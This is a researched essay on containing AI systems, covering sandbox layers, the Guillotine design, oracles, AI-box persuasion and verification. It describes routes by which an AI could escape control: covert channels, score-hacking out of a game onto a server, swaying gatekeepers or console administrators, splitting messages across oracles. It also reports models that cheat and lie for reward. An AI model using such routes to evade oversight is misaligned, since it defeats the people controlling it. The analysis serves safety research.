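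### Building a system that always halts

Melo and colleagues want developers to build systems that people can check instead of trying to verify whatever training produces. Their main requirement is that the system always halts. An ordinary neural network meets this requirement because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output. A language model, which writes one piece of text at a time, might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so developers cut it off after a set number of steps. But an agent calls the model in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

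If the system always halts and its inputs have a fixed maximum length, someone could in principle run it on every input and check every output. Both conditions matter. Consider a program that receives a number *n*, runs another program *T* for *n* steps, and does harm if *T* has finished by then. This program always halts, but if *n* has no limit, some input causes harm if and only if *T* eventually halts. No general procedure can therefore determine whether such programs are safe.

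Melo and colleagues are clear that halting makes a system's alignment decidable but doesn't ensure it. The agent in the sandbox has to stop after two hours, but it could use the stolen password in the first minute. If it starts a program on another machine, that program may keep running after the agent has stopped.

They also describe a way to avoid checking all the inputs. A separate program, the judge, examines each output before it leaves the system, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. Proving that every output satisfies the judge is then easy, provided the network and the judge always halt and the judge approves the default. However, somebody still has to write a judge that correctly identifies harmful outputs, which brings back the problem of stating the rule.

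This proof isn't evidence of self-restraint either. The network could propose the forbidden connection every time and the guarantee would still hold, because the judge restrains it. The judge works like an external limit, even though Melo and colleagues present it as part of the system's architecture.

Another of their suggestions, closer to a built-in limit, is to give the system a goal in which the penalty for continuing rises over time until it exceeds any possible reward. That helps only if the system pursues the goal its designers wrote down, and training may have given it a different one.

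### Systems that change themselves

Suppose an AI updates itself every night. Each update runs one more step of some program *T* and doesn't change the AI's behaviour unless *T* has halted, in which case it installs a harmful version. The AI is safe today and each update is simple, but it will stay safe forever only if *T* never halts. Because no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program halts, none can determine which self-modifying systems will remain safe.

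Gumbau Mezquita (2026) develops this idea into a much stronger claim in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He represents self-modification as a rule that turns one program into the next, and uses Rice's theorem to show that, for some such rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the change will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. He concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he says are no longer general.

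This conclusion goes too far. His theorem covers all programs, but he applies it to programs already certified as safe, for which the question may be easy. In his own example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the change makes any program fail on all inputs but one, so anyone who knows the program is safe now can be certain the change will make it unsafe.

The result also no longer holds if developers restrict the changes a system can make to itself, as Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges. For example, they could let an AI rewrite everything except the judge that screens its outputs. Its behaviour could then keep changing indefinitely, but every version would still satisfy the judge. Developers could also pause the system after each change until someone has checked the new version. The first approach rules out some improvements, and the second causes delays that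 could become very long.

### Trusting an equally strong successor

A more specific problem arises when an AI has to prove that its successor is safe. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building similar agents with similar goals, which then do the same, like a pattern of repeating tiles. They found that the most straightforward version runs into a problem now called the Löbian obstacle.

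Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a logical system *L*, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one at a time, because the reason for building a better agent is that it will think of things the first one hasn't. The first agent therefore needs a general argument, which might go like this:

1. The successor will take an action only if *L* proves that the action is safe.
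2. Whatever *L* proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

Step 2 runs into Löb's theorem (1955), which applies to any logical system strong enough to reason about arithmetic and its own proofs. If such a system can prove "if *L* proves *X*, then *X* is true", where *L* is the system itself, it can already prove *X*. Establishing step 2 for every statement would include false ones like 0 = 1, so *L* could prove that 0 = 1. It could then prove anything, which would make its safety proofs worthless.

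The first agent can get around this by using a stronger system that proves *L* trustworthy, while its successor uses *L*. But the successor then needs a weaker system for its own successor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that trust here means a formal proof that later agents' conclusions will be true, and that each generation has less logical strength to provide one.

The obstacle is mainly a problem for plans in which AI systems certify one another through an unlimited series of upgrades. It doesn't show that the successor is unsafe, and it doesn't prevent people from proving something about both agents with a stronger system than either uses, although they have to take that system on trust.

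An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't need certainty about its successor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to such agents. They also sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected value would preserve their properties over time.

These results are about idealised agents, and the properties an agent preserves could be bad ones. Probabilistic trust can also decline over many upgrades. If each upgrade independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of removing the agent's self-restraint, the chance that the self-restraint survives 10,000 upgrades is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

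### Guaranteed safe AI

None of these theorems rules out designing systems so that their behavior can be proved safe. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that this is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. They propose writing formal rules about what may happen in physical, digital and social systems, and requiring an AI to supply a proof that each action it recommends obeys them. People wouldn't need to understand how the AI arrived at the action.

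A simple program can supervise a powerful AI by requiring a proof that each action is safe, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The AI might search for weeks for a proof that the program can check in seconds. Gumbau Mezquita argues that anything able to supervise a general AI must itself be a general AI, which would then need its own supervisor. A proof checker avoids that regress because it only has to follow the steps of the proof. It doesn't have to solve the halting problem, because it refuses any action that comes without a valid proof. However, this means it also refuses safe actions whose proofs are too long or too hard to find.

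Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, group approaches of this kind under one name and describe three components that they share.

| Component | What it does | In the software example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings | A model of the sandbox, the network and the payment program |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | No data reaches an unlisted machine |
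| Verifier | Supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model | A proof covering every command the agent can issue |

They want developers to carry the burden of proof once a system passes certain thresholds of risk or capability, as makers of other safety-critical systems do. They also think such guarantees could be feasible without making the systems uncompetitive.

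Critics have doubted this since before either proposal appeared. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Goertzel also doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a general AI would stay close to its original goal, except for an imaginary design that needs an infeasible amount of computing power. The first point seems less pressing, since a sandbox proof depends on how computers work and not on the latest physics. But Tegmark and Omohundro's programme also needs models of human society, which are much less reliable than models of computers or physics.

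Even a good proof can fail because of what its model leaves out. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years, including developing the methods. It assumed that the hardware worked correctly. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that could leak data across barriers in software. A proof about the software alone could not rule out such leaks.

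Researchers have also verified neural networks, but only when the networks were small or the properties were narrow. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons in its hidden layers. Today's leading language models are far larger, and "do not leave your authorised scope" is much harder to formalise than a rule about when a drone should turn. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have proved anything comparable about such a model, let alone that it will restrain itself for years.

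In the near term, engineers are therefore more likely to prove things about the barriers around an agent than about the agent itself. For example, the program that decides which network connections to allow can be short and follow a simple list. A proof that it follows the list doesn't depend on how developers trained the agent, so it remains valid when engineers swap in a new model, as long as the new model can't alter the program or get around it.

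## Why do some argue that containment must come first?

If engineers can prove more about a firewall than about the agent behind it, it seems sensible to make the firewall the main safeguard. People who want containment to come first usually combine this idea with a worry about mistakes that nobody can undo. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A serious error with a powerful AI could be irreversible.
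2. Nobody has shown that a powerful AI will restrain itself over the long term.
3. An external limit works whatever the system wants.
4. People can inspect a limit more easily than they can inspect a mind.
5. Safety should therefore rest on external limits.

"Mind" here means whatever inside the system determines what it pursues, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious.

### Suleyman's version

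Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, wrote on X on January 7, 2026, "You can't steer something you can't control." According to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026), he defines containment as the ability to set boundaries on a system, restrict its agency and enforce constraints. He thinks the industry has wrongly put alignment before containment, because alignment without enforceable limits is little more than "asking nicely".

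The remark about steering can reasonably be read to mean that developers align a system by trial and error. They train it, look at what it does and train it again, which they can do only while they are still able to stop it and change it. If an unfinished agent copied itself to machines elsewhere, its developers could retrain the original, but the copies would carry on as before. On this reading, containment comes first in time because it preserves the chance to correct mistakes. Alignment is still necessary, since containment can keep a system from doing harm without aligning it.

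Suleyman had made a longer case in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), an essay announcing a new research team. He asks how people will "contain (secure and control), let alone align" a system designed to keep getting smarter. Every company and government would therefore have to do both "in perpetuity". He says he has met nobody with a reassuring answer.

Suleyman proposes building systems that specialise in a field such as medicine and have little autonomy. He cites Microsoft's diagnostic system, which he says solved 85% of a medical journal's difficult case challenges, compared with about 20% for doctors. Such a system has to read a case, ask for tests and name a disease, which it can do without an email account or permission to start programs on other machines. He expects specialised systems to be easier to contain and align.

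The essay doesn't propose a cap on computing power, though Microsoft had recently been under one. Its contract with OpenAI barred it from training models above a certain computing threshold, which Suleyman told Fortune (2025) was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. The cap was part of a commercial deal, so his complaint doesn't contradict his views on safety, but a company that accepted a similar cap for safety reasons would face a similar limitation.

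Suleyman also asks for alignment. In his essay, he calls for "provable, robust containment and alignment" and for an AI that "won't, that can't open a Pandora's Box", which covers both self-restraint ("won't") and external limits ("can't"). In another 2025 article, *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI*, he describes the goal as a system that is "contained, value-aligned" and focused on human well-being.

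His idea of containment was even broader in 2023. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he cited aircraft, which he said strict licensing had made "unbelievably safe". His book that year called for a lock combining engineering, ethical values and government regulation. His position therefore gives less support than his slogan suggests to the view that external limits can replace self-restraint.

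### What Microsoft asks of its models

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, the draft describes the company's models as subordinate, aligned and contained, and says a model should fail a task if completing it would break a rule.

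Many of Microsoft's requirements for its AI models call for self-restraint. For example, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), models must respect attempts to shut them down, remain within their authorised scope, and not seek extra access or bypass restrictions in their environment.

Infobae's *Microsoft comparte el Código de Conducta* (2026) says that Microsoft plans to build safety restrictions into its models during training as well as deployment. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company also asked the public how it could "better cement the right values in our models". Microsoft hasn't trained its current models on the Code of Conduct and expects a revised version to guide models from 2027, so nobody knows how well those models will follow it.

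Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took a purer containment-first position in a post on October 10. "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start," he wrote, as The Straits Times' *Microsoft CEO Nadella calls for ‘emergency brake’ on advanced AI* reports. He wants companies to treat a model as a possible insider threat and to make sure an authorised person can always stop it mid-task. The Indian Express' *Satya Nadella’s AI safety plan* (2026) adds that he wants safeguards outside the model and records that let people reconstruct what it did without relying on its own account.

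| Proposal | Where it appears | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Build systems for one field, such as medicine | Suleyman's essay | The developer's choice of what to build |
| Accept correction and shutdown | Microsoft's Code | The model's conduct |
| Stay in scope and don't seek more access | Microsoft's Code | The model's conduct |
| Use only the access that a task needs | Microsoft's Code | The model's conduct, unless permissions enforce it |
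| Let an authorised person stop the model mid-task | Nadella's post | Controls outside the model |
| Keep tamper-proof records of its actions | Nadella's post | Controls outside the model |

### Omohundro's scaffolding

Long before proposing provably safe systems with Tegmark, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggested starting with tightly limited AI and relaxing the limits in stages. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) compares this to building a stone arch. A half-built arch falls down, so ancient builders laid the stones over a wooden form and removed it once the arch could stand.

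In Omohundro's version, developers first build a limited system that they can prove is safe. They use it to model human values and forms of government, and to help prove that a more powerful, less limited successor is also safe. The successor then helps with the next one. He wants tight limits at the start because he expects rational systems to protect themselves, acquire resources and replicate unless people design them very carefully. He argues this in *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, the journal article behind the post.

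This plan avoids the objection that no container will hold a superintelligence forever, because each set of limits only has to last until the next system is ready. A simple program could check the limited system's proofs, but not whether they prove the right thing. If the limited system also helped write the model of human values, a mistake in that model could make a dangerous successor look safe.

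The plan also needs a system weak enough to contain but capable enough to prove things that people can't, and nobody knows whether such a system is possible. The arch analogy makes mistakes look too easy to recover from. If an arch falls because builders removed the form too soon, they can start again, but developers who loosen the limits on a powerful AI too soon might not get another attempt.

Limits on one developer's systems also don't restrict anyone else's. Omohundro therefore wanted computing infrastructure that could detect dangerous systems early, and he acknowledged that this suggested a need for pervasive surveillance. He hoped AI could reduce the loss of privacy by looking only for precisely defined dangerous behaviour.

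### When no catastrophic option exists

Sceptics sometimes compare containing a superintelligence to playing chess against a far better player. You can't predict which move will beat you, but you can be fairly sure that you will lose. Some advocates of containment reply that the container's designer, unlike a chess player, sets the rules. The designer could start with a king and three rooks and give the AI only a king. Even the best chess program can't win from that position, because a lone king can't deliver checkmate.

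The same advocates would apply this idea to the people around the system. Staff could work in short shifts so that nobody spends long talking to the AI, and the people who talk to it would have no power to release it.

The chess reply leads to the strongest form of the containment argument. If none of a system's options could lead to catastrophe, the system can't cause one, whatever its motives. This is true however intelligent the system is, and nobody needs to predict what it will do.

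Some systems already meet this condition in practice. Nobody examines the motives of a chess program on a disconnected laptop, because none of its moves could cause a catastrophe. It is harder to know that a more capable and more useful system also has no way to cause one.

Let *q* be the chance that engineers have overlooked a catastrophic option, and *r* the chance that the system would take that option if it existed. The chance of catastrophe is then

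*q* × *r*

If *q* is exactly zero, *r* makes no difference. But suppose *q* is 1%. A system that would certainly take the option poses a 1% risk of catastrophe, while one that would take it 1% of the time poses a 0.01% risk. The system's motives still change the risk a hundredfold, even though the engineers are 99% sure their container is sound.

To make *q* zero, engineers would have to consider combinations of actions as well as single ones. A system limited to one yes-or-no answer a day can produce about a billion (2³⁰) different sequences in 30 days. Every sequence is harmless if the questions are about whether a film is worth watching, but a single wrong answer could be catastrophic if a laboratory asks whether a modified virus is safe to release. The number of words that leave the container therefore matters less than what people do with them.

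The designer of a sandbox doesn't control everything it depends on. The Meltdown and Spectre flaws, for example, were in the processors, which the designer usually buys ready-made. An AI system also needs tools, accounts or network connections to do useful work, and each one developers give it is something else it could use to get around its containment.

### Does irreversibility favour containment?

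Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control so far that people can no longer reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down. After losing control in this way, developers couldn't just fix the model and try again. Nadella's emergency brake is meant to prevent this, but Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method of training AI on human feedback, argues that shutting down a large group of rogue AI systems would be harder than it sounds.

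The danger of an irreversible error calls for caution about every safeguard, including containment. Developers who trust a flawed sandbox could lose control just as permanently as those who trust a flawed model. But containment has the advantage that errors inside a sound container stay reversible. If the agent ruins the copy of the payment program, the engineer can delete the copy and start again.

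Christiano is also more pessimistic about self-restraint than the argument requires. According to Rob Wiblin's introduction to the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano argues that current training produces models that increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, that penalising this sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. If he is right, developers have too little evidence that models will restrain themselves in the long term, and some evidence that they won't.

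An external limit that works does so regardless of the system's goals, but whether it works depends on the system's capabilities. A locked door stops honest and dishonest visitors alike, but it doesn't stop a skilled locksmith. Critics who call external limits brittle expect AI systems to become very skilled at getting past them.

### Is a barrier easier to verify than a mind?

A small barrier is usually easier to check than the model it contains. An engineer can read a list of approved network connections in a few minutes, but no one can read a large neural network that way. Nadella wants to use this difference by surrounding unpredictable models with "strong, deterministic system design", as NDTV Profit's *Call For Kill Switch* (2026) reports. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and starting state. An ordinary firewall also cannot detect when it is being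 tested.

But the list is only a small part of the barrier, which also includes the operating system, the processor, the staff who can change the settings and anyone who supplies software to the company. Linux, the operating system on most servers, has more than 30 million lines of code. At the pace of the seL4 proof, verifying all of it would take roughly 70,000 person-years. No single machine uses all of that code, and better tools would help, but most companies' sandboxes depend on far more software than anyone has verified.

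Testing the barrier has a weakness too. A contained system may search for the one fault that lets it out, so the barrier's failure rate depends on how well the system searches. If today's agents fail to escape in 10,000 attempts, engineers learn something useful about those agents but much less about how the barrier would perform against a stronger one. Irving has a similar worry about alignment tests.

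Engineers can often verify a limit more easily when it is simple and the system has few ways to interact with it. For example, it is easier to check that the network cable to a locked room has been cut than to check a model's goals. It is much less clear that limits on a cloud service with hundreds of permissions and several outside suppliers are easier to check than the model's goals.

### "No proof of restraint, therefore limits"

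Suleyman's essay says that nobody has a reassuring answer about how to contain a superintelligence or how to align it. This undermines the argument for putting containment first. It also undermines the reverse argument, that safety should rest on alignment because nobody has proved that any container will hold a superintelligence while it does useful work.

The argument therefore depends on whether there is better evidence that containment will hold than that the AI will restrain itself. There is much better evidence for containment when an agent runs on a machine with no network connection, but nobody has good evidence for either when a system is far more capable than the people guarding it.

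Developers can also use both safeguards, or decide not to build the system yet. Suleyman has promised to halt work on systems that might go rogue, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. He has also said he would call for everyone to stop developing AI if consciousness began to emerge in training, according to Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026). Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the means to stop later when it matters most.

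The premises more easily support a more modest conclusion, that developers shouldn't loosen the limits on a system until they have good evidence that it will restrain itself. This puts containment first without claiming that containment is enough. It also gives developers a reason to invest in better limits, as the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recommend, while work on alignment continues.

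### Useful work inside the limits

Even this conclusion assumes that a system can do enough inside its limits to be worth running. If it can't, its owners will be tempted to loosen the limits, or customers will move to a rival with fewer restrictions. Suleyman recognises this as a collective action problem, because developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster.

He acknowledged to Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor that Microsoft will have to give up some capability to keep people in control. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) replies that the unpredictability of today's models is part of what makes them powerful. But he thinks Microsoft's business customers would be happy with average intelligence and superhuman reliability. A more limited system might therefore be the better product for them.

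Limits reduce a system's usefulness least when people can check its work without giving it more access. A doctor can order another test before acting on a diagnosis, and a chemist can test a proposed drug in the laboratory. Limits reduce usefulness much more when the job itself requires access, as it does for an agent that manages a company's servers for a month.

The engineer with the payment program is somewhere in between. If the sandbox has no route to the outside server, the engineer has to fetch the missing library by hand, which might take ten minutes. That is a minor delay if it happens once. But if agents across the company need something from outside 30 times a day, fetching it all by hand takes five hours a day, and sooner or later somebody will suggest opening the route.

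## How does isolation work, and what does it cost?

Opening the route would let the missing library in, but it would also let the agents send data out. Engineers would like to let the library in without letting data out, but computer scientists have known for half a century that this is hard.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer wants the program to produce an answer without passing the data to the program's owner. Wrong answers would show the customer that the program works badly, but a leak usually leaves no visible sign.

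Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Some go through storage, such as a file that the program can write and others can read. Some go through legitimate channels, such as the bill that the program's owner has to see. The rest go through covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information. For example, a supplier installs a household electricity meter to work out the bill, but anyone who reads it every hour can tell when the family is on holiday. Similarly, a confined program affects the computer it shares with other programs, and any effect, however small, can carry a message, even if slowly.

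The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call on any other program. Lampson dismissed this as "quite impractical", because a program normally needs the operating system even to read a file. His alternative was to let it call on other programs as long as those are also confined or the customer trusts them not to leak. The operating system has to be one of the trusted programs, so its developers have to find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that they could do this rigorously in a system of even moderate complexity. Blocking the channels may also mean slowing programs down on purpose. To reduce that slowdown, customers who can tolerate some leakage could instead limit how much information the covert channels can carry.

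Lampson's program could safely tell the customer anything, because the customer already owned the data. AI makes the problem harder in this respect, since an AI system's answer to the customer may be the most dangerous thing that leaves the container when nobody is sure what goals the system is pursuing.

### The layers, from the inside out

Engineers usually put several barriers around a program they don't trust. Each barrier depends on something outside it that the program isn't supposed to reach.

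| Layer | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The operating system gives the program its own memory and controls which files it can open | The operating system enforces those rules without exploitable faults |
| Virtual machine | The program runs in a simulated computer with its own operating system | The hypervisor, the software that runs the simulated computer, is sound, and so is the processor |
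| Separate hardware | The system has a real computer to itself | The hardware and its built-in software are sound, and its only links to other machines are the approved ones |
| Disconnected network | No cable or wireless link leads outside | Staff don't add connections, and the equipment doesn't give off readable signals |
| Guarded building | Guards control who and what goes in and out | Nobody deceives, bribes or persuades the guards and staff |

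In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) looked for weaknesses in most of these layers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. They found that researchers were still discovering faults in operating-system sandboxes and the leading virtual machines. Virtual machines also worked badly with graphics processors, which do most of the computing for AI, because those chips shared memory with the rest of the computer without the protections that ordinary processors have. Developers have had ten years to fix those faults, but researchers disclosed two more, Meltdown and Spectre, only two years after the paper.

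Disconnecting the network, often called air-gapping, seems more robust. But developers sometimes create a connection to get around a technical problem, and a disconnected system can still interfere with things inside the room. For example, it might alter the records of its own test or change the hardware in a way that affects the next test. Babcock and colleagues therefore want a container to protect its logs, let testers repeat a run exactly, and return the hardware to a clean state after each run.

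They illustrate the danger with a very capable system that developers train to get high scores in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code in the game and set the score to the largest number it can store, and the AI might find these bugs too. If the software around the game can record even larger scores, the AI would have a reason to break into that as well, which would let it run code on a real server. It would cross both boundaries because each crossing allowed a much higher score, even though it never had a goal of escaping.

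Any layer may have a fault, so Babcock and colleagues recommend using several different ones. A system can then attack an outer layer only after breaking through the inner ones. They would place alarms in the outer layers, where the system can't easily find them or switch them off, so that a break in the first barrier warns the developers while the others still hold.

The system's output can get past all five layers if someone reads a file the system has written, believes the file is useful and carries it out of the building.

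### The Guillotine design

Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, describe a container for an AI that may be actively trying to get out. They combine most of the layers above in one design, which works as follows:

1. **Separate processors.** In an ordinary virtual machine, the program and the hypervisor can share a processor, and each may leave traces there that the other can detect. Guillotine gives them separate processor cores and separate memory. The model's cores have no wiring to the hypervisor's memory, while the hypervisor can pause the model, read and change its memory, or switch it off. It also prevents the model from adding new code to itself as it runs.
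2. **Supervised requests.** The model can't contact a network, disk or graphics processor directly. It writes a request in a shared area of memory, and the hypervisor decides whether to carry it out. The hypervisor can therefore record everything that goes in or out.
3. **A misbehaviour detector.** Another program examines these records and the model's internal state, and raises an alarm if it finds something suspicious.
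4. **Tighter isolation.** After an alarm, a control console can move the model to one of the stricter levels in the table below.

| Level | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Standard | It can send and receive data through the supervised channels |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts some of its channels or keeps fuller records |
| Severed | It loses every channel but stays on, so that people can study it |
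| Offline | Its power and network cables disconnect, and staff can reconnect them |
| Decapitation | The cables are beyond repair, and staff have to replace them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or another physical method destroys the hardware |

Seven administrators run the console. At least five must agree to loosen the model's isolation, but three are enough to tighten it. If the model wins over four administrators, it is still one vote short of looser isolation, and the other three can still shut it down. If it wins over a fifth, those five can loosen its isolation, and the remaining two are too few to shut it down.

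Suppose the model has a 10% chance of persuading each administrator, independently of the others. Its chance of persuading at least five of the seven is about 1 in 5,700. But an argument that convinces one administrator may well convince the rest, which would be a common-cause failure. In the extreme case, an argument works on all seven or on none, so the chance is 10% again and the vote adds no protection.

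Mickens and colleagues compare the physical switches to the fail-safes in nuclear power plants and aircraft. The console and the hypervisor send each other regular signals, and if either stops receiving them, the system goes offline. Similarly, electromagnets in many nuclear reactors hold the control rods above the core, so a power cut drops the rods and stops the chain reaction. The designers also want inspectors to check the hardware in person, as happens under nuclear arms treaties, and want the law to require dangerous models to run on such systems.

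The paper reports no prototype or test, so there is no evidence yet of how well Guillotine would work or how much it would slow a model down. Guillotine needs processors with special wiring and a hypervisor that engineers have formally verified, as they did with seL4. Mickens and colleagues accept that this would make a model more expensive to run, and suggest that lawmakers reduce the legal liability of companies that use Guillotine.

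A more basic gap is the misbehaviour detector, which they treat as a black box that somebody else will supply. They mention several existing techniques it could use, but the stricter levels help only if the detector or the administrators notice a problem in time. The design also covers only models that have finished training. At the standard level, a model can still hold long conversations with its users, and the special wiring doesn't stop it from persuading them to do something unwise.

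### What a list of approved answers can guarantee

At the severed level, a model can't pass anything to its users, so it is useless to them. To benefit from an AI system, people have to do something differently because of its output. A weather forecast, for instance, is useful because some people take an umbrella after reading it. No container can block all of a model's influence and still let people benefit from it, so its designers have to decide how much influence to allow.

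Designers can limit an isolated AI to a small set of outputs. Suppose doctors write and vet 1,024 standard replies for a medical AI, and a simple program blocks everything else. Because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, each reply carries at most 10 bits, as much as ten yes-or-no answers. After 1,000 replies, the system has sent at most 10,000 bits, which is 1,250 characters, or roughly 200 words of ordinary text.

This limit holds however intelligent the system is and whatever its goals. It can't send out a copy of itself in 10,000 bits, and it can't write a personal appeal to the doctor on duty, because no such appeal is on the list. The designers have to set the timing and format of the replies in advance. If the system can choose when to answer, it can also send information through the delay, which raises the total above 10 bits a reply.

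Limiting a system's replies doesn't limit what people do with them, even if the system can answer only yes or no. A reply such as "Double the dose" may cure one patient and kill another.

The doctors also could not vet every combination of replies. At one minute per check, a doctor could get through the list in about 17 hours, but checking every ordered pair would take about two years of nonstop work, and checking every sequence of three would take about 2,000 years.

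Isolation makes a system much less useful for some jobs and only slightly less useful for others. A list of 1,024 diagnoses might be enough for a system that only has to name a disease. But an agent that repairs a payment program has to send back code, and 10,000 bits is only about 30 lines.

### Oracles

In AI research, an "oracle" is a system that can only answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) assesses various ways of controlling an oracle and finds considerable difficulties even with such a restricted system. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong concludes that developers should always use physical barriers, but that these aren't enough to make an oracle safe, mainly because it could manipulate the people who read its answers.

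He prefers crude barriers to clever ones. A superintelligence might find a way to hack an advanced electronic lock, but it can't break down a wall without limbs. He also suggests that people check a random sample of the oracle's answers, and choose the sample only after it has answered so that it can't know which answers they will check. If 1,000 sampled answers are all correct, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.3% by the rule of three. But checking works only for questions that people could eventually solve themselves, and developers would want a superintelligent oracle largely for questions that people can't solve.

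Even so, Armstrong considers an oracle safer than an AI that acts freely. One reason he gives is that people with opposed values would want very different things from an AI that acts in the world, but nearly all of them could agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, offer two more specific designs. They assume that the oracle is extremely intelligent and could think of at least one answer that would lead people to release it. Like the medical system, their low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a short list of answers that are probably safe.

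They also give a smaller example of how safe answers can combine into a dangerous one. Suppose designers are confident that no 5-bit message can do harm, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the other 5. This is fine if they can check the first half before they run the second oracle. Otherwise, each oracle might supply half of a harmful 10-bit message.

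Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. Usually the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote, so it gains nothing by writing something manipulative. In symbols, its reward is

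*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if the machine hides the answer and 0 otherwise, *o* is the answer, *F* is what really happens, and *S* is a score for accuracy. With a score such as −(*F* − *o*)², the oracle does best by giving the average value it expects for *F* in a world where nobody sees its forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. In their simulation, publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the network predicts 6, the company makes 7.8.

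An ordinary oracle rewarded for accuracy would do better to predict 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. Its forecast would be perfect, but only because it had changed the company's profit. A formal analysis in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms that the counterfactual oracle has no incentive to make such self-fulfilling prophecies. But its published forecasts are wrong whenever publication changes the result. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

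Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that both designs are safe and useful if people follow the precautions, even with a superintelligence. But the counterfactual oracle is safe only if it actually pursues the reward and can't tamper with the machine that issues it. The low-bandwidth oracle must have goals that concern only its current answer. Otherwise, it might spread a harmful message across many safe ones. Training may not produce a system with these goals. Like Bostrom's tokens, these designs therefore depend partly on the system's goals, not only on external limits.

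### The person who reads the answer

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky tested whether an AI that could communicate only by text could persuade a person to release it. He played the AI, and volunteers played gatekeepers who could give it access to the outside world. By Armstrong's account, the gatekeepers stood to receive $10 if they kept him in, and he persuaded three out of five to let him out. Babcock and colleagues say that other people have since obtained the same result.

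This shows that a person playing the gatekeeper can lose such a game, but it is poor evidence of how often real gatekeepers would give in. With three successes in five attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers knew that nobody would be harmed if they gave in, and $10 is a small incentive. Yudkowsky also kept the conversations secret, so other researchers can't study what worked. On the other hand, a real system might be far more persuasive than he was.

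There is now much better evidence about AI persuasion in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

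The human persuaders had strong incentives. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics. They were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and the best could win £1,000. The researchers later gave 43 of them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | Lead of the unrestricted AI |
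|---|---|---|
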